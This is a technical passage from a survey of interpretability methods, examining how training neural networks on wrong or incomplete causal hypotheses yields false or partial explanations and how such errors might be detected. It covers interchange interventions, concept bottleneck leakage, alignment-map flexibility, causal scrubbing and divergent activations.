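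Gupta and colleagues then looked for such effects in real networks. They trained transformers on 16 tasks, with and without the strictness loss, which penalises any effect from the unaligned parts. Each hypothesis was a program that solved the task, so none was wrong. All the networks reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on held-out data. They then swapped one part at a time and counted how often the answer changed.

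After ordinary interchange training, several parts of the network that had no role in the program had a large effect on the answer. After strict training, such parts had little or no effect, except when they were set to zero, as described earlier. The researchers found the same pattern when they measured changes in the network's output probabilities instead of its answer.

They conclude that the ordinary networks did not correctly implement the programs. The explanation passed every test of whether the aligned parts do what the program specifies, but it was false if it also meant that nothing else in the network affects the answer.

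A hypothesis with a missing variable makes this more likely, because the network then needs some unaligned part to produce the right output, like the unit for a AND c in the small alarm network. Gupta and colleagues did not test incomplete hypotheses, so it is unclear how large the effect would be in practice.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that networks with incomplete concepts use unnamed information, and asks what would make this harmless. Suppose we can split each concept's representation into a part C̄ᵢ, which changes when someone corrects the concept, and a remainder Rᵢ, which does not. Write R for all the remainders together. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

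- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders contain all the information about the answer that the listed concepts lack.
- **Localisation:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where −i means all the other concepts. The correctable part tells us about as much about the answer as the true concept should.

In the alarm with the single concept V = a AND b, a side channel that holds R = a AND c is sufficient because it supplies the missing 0.49 bits. Localisation also holds approximately, because V adds 0.49 bits about the answer once R is known, close to the 0.47 bits that the true concept provides on its own. If the side channel instead holds the finished answer, R = y, it is still sufficient, but V adds nothing and localisation fails.

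To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss for the network's answer after someone has set every concept to its true value:

full-correction loss = average of Loss[right answer, f(true concepts, R)]

If f is flexible enough, the lowest possible value of this loss is H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). The first term depends only on the data, so training can't change it. Minimising the loss therefore maximises the information about Y that R adds to the concepts, which is the sufficiency condition.

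This proof assumes that corrections change only the concepts. It doesn't show that the network will use them. The alarm with R = y also has zero loss, even though it ignores V. Espinosa Zarlenga recognises that the loss does not guarantee localisation, but argues that training tends to favour it because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. If training keeps supplying the true concept in one place, reading it there should be simpler than storing another copy elsewhere.

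The experiments gave some support for this. After Espinosa Zarlenga added the loss, networks that had stopped responding properly to corrections on the shortened list of bird concepts began to improve with each correction. Results on four other tasks were broadly similar.

The method worked less well when a correction erased the hidden information. On an animal dataset, using only 9 of its 85 attributes, jointly trained networks with one score per concept started out more accurate than independently trained ones. But they became less accurate as corrections accumulated, because each correction overwrote a score that also carried information beyond its concept.

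### Does similar use of concepts make an explanation true?

Espinosa Zarlenga's main evidence about explanations comes from comparing weights in the two 22-concept bird networks described earlier, the strict one and the one with a side channel of 500 unlabelled units. In both, the answer predictor computed a weighted sum of the units. For each bird species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights in each network and counted how many appeared on both lists.

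| Networks compared | Average overlap out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Two strict networks with different random starting points | 4.45 |
| Strict network and side-channel network with the full-correction loss | 4.31 |
| Strict network and side-channel network without that loss | 2.01 |

The network with the added loss had almost the same ranking of most important concepts as a strict network would, even though it could also use 500 other units. This also held for lists of other lengths. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why, if we call the strict network interpretable, we shouldn't call this one interpretable too.

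The largest weights may not decide the answer, because a unit contributes its weight multiplied by its value. A concept score lies between 0 and 1, so a concept with a weight of 4 can contribute at most 4. The 500 unlabelled units have no such limit on their values. If each had a weight of only 0.1 and a value of 1, together they would contribute 50, and none of them would appear in the top five weights.

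The accuracies suggest that the side channel mattered. The network with the side channel identified 73.3% of the birds and the strict network identified 47.6%, so for at least a quarter of the birds, the first was right and the second was wrong. If the two networks used the concepts in nearly the same way, as the weights suggest, then the unlabelled units must explain most of those differences.

A good response to corrections is not conclusive evidence either. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with the full-correction loss but no concept labels, treating 22 of its neurons as if they were concept scores. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the neurons partly came to represent the concepts, with an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for the labelled concepts in the side-channel network. The ordinary network could therefore make good use of a concept that a person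 supplied, even though its own concept scores were less reliable as an explanation.

Parisini and colleagues describe another way corrections can mislead. Some networks represent each concept by two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects the right one. In two of five datasets, the list for the true value contained more information about the answer than the other list. A correction could therefore improve the answer by supplying this extra information, even if the network did not use the concept as a person would. They also cite earlier work in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts hardly affected the accuracy of such networks.

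Even so, the overlap result is reasonable evidence that the named concepts affect the side-channel network's answers roughly as the weights indicate. It supports the claim that the network's explanation is true but partial, not that it is as complete as a strict network's.

### False and incomplete explanations

An explanation of the network is false if any part of it is wrong, for example if a unit doesn't represent the concept it is named after, or if changing the unit doesn't have the stated effect. It is incomplete if every part is right but something else also affects the answer. Whether a wrong hypothesis leads to a false or an incomplete explanation depends on the kind of error and on the training method. In the table, the rows on side channels and wrong rules are based on reasoning from the alarm example and the properties of the losses. The other rows are based on the experiments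 above or in earlier sections.

| Error in the hypothesis | Training | Explanation of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | Independent, with rounded scores | True and complete, but the network makes mistakes |
| Missing concept | Joint, with soft scores | False, because the scores mean more than their names |
| Missing concept | Side channel that holds only what is missing | True but incomplete |
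| Missing concept | Side channel that holds the whole answer | False, because the concepts have no effect |
| Irrelevant concepts | Sequential, with soft scores | False, because the answer depends on unintended details of the scores |
| Rule too simple | Joint, with soft scores | False, because the scores contain combinations of concepts |
| Wrong concept labels | Any bottleneck | False, because the names don't match what the units represent |
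| Wrong rule | Interchange, with zero swap loss | True of the aligned parts, but wrong about the task |
| None | Interchange, without the strictness loss | True of the aligned parts, but possibly incomplete |

A missing concept can lead to any of the three outcomes, so knowing that the list of concepts is incomplete doesn't tell us whether the explanation is false. That depends on where the network puts the missing information. It is harder for a side channel to make a false rule or a wrong label harmless, because adding information elsewhere doesn't correct the wrong claim already in the explanation.

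A true explanation may leave out the part that someone needs. Suppose the named concepts narrow a photograph down to three similar species of gull, and the unlabelled units choose between them. "Grey back, white head, yellow beak" would correctly explain why the network answered with a gull, but the same explanation would fit all three species, so a birdwatcher couldn't learn from it why the network chose this one.

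## Can a wrong hypothesis be detected after training?

A network trained with interchange interventions will usually have a high interchange intervention accuracy, because it was trained to pass that test. A high score could mean that the network follows the hypothesis, or that it has learned to pass the test in some other way. A low score suggests that something is wrong, though not necessarily the hypothesis, since networks sometimes fail to fit correct hypotheses too.

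Some errors are easy to find by running the hypothesis on labelled examples, without looking at the network. For the alarm, the single input (1, 0, 1) refutes hypothesis 3. A wrong hypothesis is harder to detect when it gives the right answer on every available example.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

A high score is weaker evidence for a hypothesis when researchers have more freedom to choose how it aligns with the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers can choose any alignment, even a perfect score is not evidence that the hypothesis is correct.

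An alignment can assign a variable to particular neurons, or researchers can first convert a layer's activations into a new list of numbers and assign the variable to some of those. To swap the variable, they convert the activations from both inputs, copy the chosen numbers from the source to the base, and convert the result back. This conversion, called an alignment map, must be reversible, but it can range from a simple rotation to an arbitrarily complex function.

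The theorem states that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
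- The network is large enough to give each variable its own place, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

For any alarm network that gives the right answers, the proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. The eight inputs are numbered from 1 for (0, 0, 0) to 8 for (1, 1, 1), and the map converts the network's activations for input n into the pair (n, n). The first number represents the variable V and the second is spare. Because n identifies the whole input, the first number always determines the value of V.

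Swapping V from the source (0, 0, 1), which is number 2, into the base (1, 0, 0), which is number 5, gives the pair (2, 5). No ordinary input produces this pair, so the map can convert it back into any unused activations. Hypothesis 1 predicts that the alarm rings, so we choose activations that make the network ring the alarm. To match the variable V1 of hypothesis 2 instead, we would choose activations that keep the alarm silent. Filling in all 56 pairs of unequal numbers this way gives a perfect score for either hypothesis.

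The eight pairs of equal numbers are ordinary inputs, so the hypothesis has to agree with the network's answers on them. This is why the theorem needs the last condition, and why even this method can't match hypothesis 3 to a working alarm. For larger networks, the proof builds a map for one layer at a time and uses unused activations to carry information about earlier variables. There are always unused activations, because a countable set of inputs can't produce every real number.

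Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily such maps can be learned, using Pythia, a family of language models, and a name-completion task. After a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi, for example, the model has to complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The hypothesis had one variable, which recorded whether the two names reappeared in the same order or in reverse. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task.

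When the map was a small reversible neural network, the hypothesis matched 100% of swaps in untrained models of every size, whose weights were random. These models could not do the task, so they did not meet the theorem's last condition, and the map must have supplied the ability they lacked. In the largest model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, the most complicated map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. A rotation scored almost perfectly only at the end, roughly in line with the model's own accuracy.

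However, the learned maps gave low interchange intervention accuracy on names that were not in their training data. In a separate task, one hypothesis matched the network on only about half of the swaps with every kind of map, probably because even the most complicated map was too small. These experiments covered untrained, partly trained and fully trained networks, but none trained to follow the hypothesis.

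### Restricting the map

The theorem does not apply if the map has to be a rotation, because a rotation is too simple to contain a lookup table, so a rotation can fail to match the hypothesis. In a three-layer network that compared two pairs of objects, Sutter and colleagues found that rotations matched the hypothesis much worse in the third layer than in the first two. The more complicated maps matched it almost perfectly in all three layers, so they gave no information about where the network kept its variables.

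But a rotation will miss a variable that the network stores in a more complicated way, and some small networks store variables like that. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how complicated a map to allow.

Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that the answer depends on what the explanation is for. They accept the theorem and even grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map shows how to control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that this is always a good explanation.

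Their example is the circuit that evaluates two pairs of objects in a single step. A complicated enough map makes the pair-checking hypothesis true of this circuit. But setting "the first pair matches" to false requires replacing the circuit's rule for the answer with one that depends only on the second pair. This goes well beyond changing a value the circuit already uses.

Geiger, Harding and Icard think stricter limits are needed when an explanation has to predict something new, such as the network's answers to unfamiliar inputs or its behaviour after more training. If the hypothesis describes steps that the network uses, a new input should produce the right values for those steps, whereas a lookup table has no entry for it. They cite research in which variables located with rotations helped predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task. The failure on new names fits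 this reply, because the map had learned something about the familiar names rather than a general method.

### Fixed alignment, fitted weights

The theorem depends on the freedom to adjust the map between neurons and variables. Interchange intervention training removes that freedom because the trainer chooses the neurons for each variable in advance. Training instead fits the network's weights to the swaps, whereas Sutter and colleagues kept the weights fixed and fitted the map.

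Fitting the weights can make a false hypothesis true, which is an advantage over fitting the map, but it can also produce a network that passes the test without following the hypothesis. For example, the contrived alarm with two copies of its input gives the right answer when the copies agree and matches hypothesis 3 when they differ. A large network might also memorise the labels for the swaps it saw in training. On those swaps, it would score as well as a network that follows the hypothesis, so a high score there is weak evidence for either explanation.

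The two kinds of network should differ on held-out interventions, which are swaps not used in training. In the four-digit task, the network trained without typing did slightly better than the typed one on swaps from the training data, but it failed most swaps with new combinations of digits and corners. Someone comparing the two only on the training data would therefore have chosen the untyped network.

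Some held-out swaps are harder to pass than others:

- **New pairs of familiar inputs** can expose memorised labels, but not much else.
- **New inputs** also test whether the network finds the right value for each variable in an unfamiliar example.
- **New values or combinations**, such as new names or digits in new corners, test whether the network has learned a general method.
- **Swaps of several variables at once** test whether the variables work together as the hypothesis predicts.

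Training usually swaps one variable at a time, so many combinations go untested. Suppose an alarm trained on hypothesis 2 keeps one copy of the whole input in the part for V1, another in the part for V2 and a third elsewhere. Each copy could come from a different input, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible combinations. Swapping a single variable produces only 120 of them.

The held-out swaps also lose their value as a test if the trainer keeps using them to choose the alignment or the weight on the swap loss. *PLOT*, which searches for alignments in trained networks, avoids this problem by using three separate sets of input pairs: one to find candidate locations, one to choose settings, and one for the final test.

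Detecting rare failures requires a large sample. If the hypothesis fails on 1% of swaps, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing every failure, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. The sample should also include many swaps where the hypothesis predicts a change in the answer.

Even a large sample can't expose an error that never shows up in the available inputs. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs that are always equal, whose output depends on the first. A hypothesis that names the second input as the cause still counts as a causal abstraction. Similarly, if an alarm used only the door sensor, but the door and window sensors always fired together in the data, a hypothesis that mentioned only the window sensor would pass every swap. Only an input on which the sensors disagreed could refute it.

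One reader of the post suggested adding the condition "the two inputs are equal" to such a hypothesis. According to the reply, this would make the hypothesis's predictions correct but not make it a good account of the mechanism.

### Errors that cancel on average

A false hypothesis can also pass if researchers look only at average performance. Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, replaces activations with those from other inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the replacements should not matter, so researchers often check whether the average loss stays the same. But the average can also stay the same if the loss falls on some inputs and rises on others.

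Suppose the task is XOR, but the model returns the first of the two bits. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second. If that were true, the first bit would be irrelevant, so causal scrubbing replaces it with a random value.

| Input | Right answer | Model's answer | Error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
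| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average error does not change even though the hypothesis is about the wrong bit, but comparing the errors input by input makes the mistake obvious.

This can also happen with a model that does much better than chance. Suppose a model sums a list of numbers but its total is always 2 too high. The last number is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the false hypothesis is that it doesn't affect the model's output. Replacing the last number with −1 or 1 at random leaves the error at 2 in half of the cases, reduces it to 0 in a quarter and raises it to 4 in a quarter, so the average error is still 2.

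This kind of cancellation can happen only if the model makes errors, since replacements can't improve answers that are already perfect. A network trained on a wrong hypothesis is more likely to make errors, so the average is least reliable for the networks that most need checking.

Interchange intervention accuracy avoids this problem because it checks the network against the hypothesis on each swap. But it averages the results, so the score doesn't show which swaps failed. In the small alarm network, one part holds a AND b and another holds a AND c. Hypothesis 1 gets the same score whether V is mapped to the first part or the second, but it fails on different swaps.

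### Swaps that create unnatural activations

A swap combines activations from two inputs, and the result may be unlike anything the network normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose a network has two activations, and their natural values for one class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on the circle's edge. Taking the first activation from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

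They found such shifts with three common intervention methods. A shift is often harmless, because the difference may not affect later layers. But it can activate a part of the network that stays inactive on ordinary inputs.

In their example, four activations feed into three units, and each unit outputs zero if its total input is negative. The network answers "A" if the three outputs add up to more than zero. To find out what makes the network answer "A", a researcher takes the average difference between the activations for A and B and adds it to the activations for B.

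| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The answer changes to "A" both times, as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. In the first case, however, it changes only because of unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. The experiment therefore shows little about how the network normally recognises A.

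The side effects may also appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third possible answer, C, and a number representing the context. On natural activations, the network never outputs C when this number is below 1. After the intervention, it outputs C once the number exceeds 0.75. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would not notice the change.

Grant and colleagues studied interventions on networks that were already trained, but the problem could be worse after interchange intervention training. The swap loss rewards a network for giving the output the hypothesis predicts after a swap, however the network produces it. Training could therefore create one pathway that follows the hypothesis during swaps and another that processes ordinary inputs, as in the alarm with two copies.

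One check is to compare the activations after a swap with activations from an ordinary input that should represent the same values. Under hypothesis 1, swapping V from (0, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 0) gives a = 1 and V = 1. The ordinary input (1, 0, 1) gives the same values, so the later layers should receive similar activations in both cases. A large difference would suggest that the network can distinguish a swap from an ordinary input.

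Grant and colleagues turned this comparison into a training loss for alignments. The loss pulls the activations after a swap towards the average of natural activations with the same variable values. On an artificial task with ten classes, it reduced a measure of the distance between swapped and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange intervention accuracy stayed above 99%. When they fitted alignments on some of the classes and tested them on the rest, this distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. Two alignments can therefore score equally well on familiar swaps but differ on new ones, and the distance partly predicts which will do worse.

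The comparison is impossible when the combination of values never occurs naturally. For example, the superfluous link in y = a AND (V OR b) matters only when V is 0 and b is 1, and no ordinary input produces that combination.

### Finding where a hypothesis fails

To find which inputs cause the failures behind an intermediate score, Li and colleagues draw a graph in which each input is a point. They connect two inputs if the network matches the hypothesis when values are swapped between them in either direction. A group in which every input is connected to every other is a set of inputs on which the hypothesis holds perfectly. Geiger, Lu and colleagues had earlier looked for the largest such group among 1,000 examples of a task about the logical relation between sentences.

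Finding the largest group in which every pair of inputs is connected can take too long, so Li and colleagues accept groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. They start from the best-connected inputs and add others one at a time. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, to test whether the division generalizes beyond the sample.

The alarm trained on hypothesis 3 with equal weight on the two losses still rings on (1, 0, 1). It fails on six swaps, all with (1, 0, 1) as the base. The graph would therefore connect the other seven inputs to each other but connect (1, 0, 1) to only two of them. This would lead a researcher directly to the open window that the hypothesis left out.

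Li and colleagues tried the method on a language model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, that had to remember who did what in a list of ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer". The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by storing the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of pairs were connected, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one, and badly for the six in between. A classifier using the model's internal features could select inputs on which interchange intervention accuracy was 98%.

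The method can also help repair a hypothesis. In the logic task with GPT-2-small, Li and colleagues used this grouping to find the missing variable, o1 AND o2. After adding it, they repeated the procedure at an earlier layer and found a further step, o1.

A high score within a group can be uninformative if swaps within that group should not change the output. Li and colleagues tested whether part of the language model Llama-3.1-8B held the main language of a city. Overall accuracy was only 14.3%, but it was about 98% within groups made up mostly of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Those high scores show very little because a swap between two English-speaking cities, for example, replaces English with English.

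The same thing happens with hypothesis 1 in the alarm network that holds a AND b and a AND c. With V on the first part, 13 of the 28 pairs of inputs are connected, and the two largest groups contain four inputs each. The master switch is always off in one group, and V is always 1 in the other. No swap within either group should change the answer, so neither group supports the hypothesis. Before concluding that the hypothesis holds in a group, researchers should check that the group contains swaps that the hypothesis predicts will change the answer.

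If different hypotheses work for different inputs, researchers can combine them. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) describes a causal model that uses different intermediate variables depending on the input. When adding three numbers, for example, it might start with the first two on some inputs and the last two on others. On inputs that no hypothesis explains, it uses no intermediate variables.

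This last option is always safe but explains nothing. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger measure the strength of a combined hypothesis by the number of inputs for which it specifies some intermediate step. In tests with GPT-2-small on arithmetic and logic, combined hypotheses were stronger than single ones at every level of faithfulness. But a combination with enough pieces could fit almost any set of swaps, much as a complicated alignment map can, so the rule for choosing between the pieces needs testing on new inputs too.

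### Signs of each kind of error

Concept bottlenecks need a different check, because their hypotheses do not predict the result of every swap. Researchers can plot accuracy as a person corrects more concepts. A rising curve suggests that the network uses the concepts roughly as intended. If the curve is flat while many answers are still wrong, the network may not be using the concepts. A falling curve, like that of the jointly trained networks on the animal dataset, suggests that the corrections are erasing hidden information. Leakage measures can help confirm this.

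A superfluous link is probably the hardest error to detect. Once a network has learned the link, the hypothesis describes the network correctly and can still give the right answer on every ordinary input. The only remaining objection is that a simpler hypothesis would have worked as well, which no test of this network alone can show.

The table shows where each kind of error is likely to appear. "Swaps elsewhere" are swaps of parts that the hypothesis gives no role, like those in strict training. Most entries are inferences from how the training methods work, because researchers have rarely trained networks on hypotheses they knew to be wrong.

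| Kind of error | Task loss | Held-out swaps | Swaps elsewhere | Correcting concepts | Tests under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing variable or link | High if the network has to follow the hypothesis strictly | Fail where the missing item matters, unless another part of the network supplies it | Change the answer | Accuracy stays too low, or falls | More errors when the missing item matters more often |
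| Superfluous link | Usually normal | Pass if the network has learned the link | No effect | No clear sign | Usually no sign |
| Wrong rule | High if the swap loss has most of the weight | Fail if the network keeps the right answers, pass if it adopts the rule | Change the answer if the right rule operates elsewhere | Some answers stay wrong after every correction | More errors when the rule and the task disagree more often |
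| Wrong alignment | High if the chosen part can't compute the variable or already had another use | Often fail | Change the answer if the variable is really elsewhere | Little effect, or the wrong one | No reliable sign |
| Too little detail | Normal | Pass on familiar combinations, may fail on new ones | No clear sign | The missing step can't be corrected | May fail badly, as with the untyped digits |
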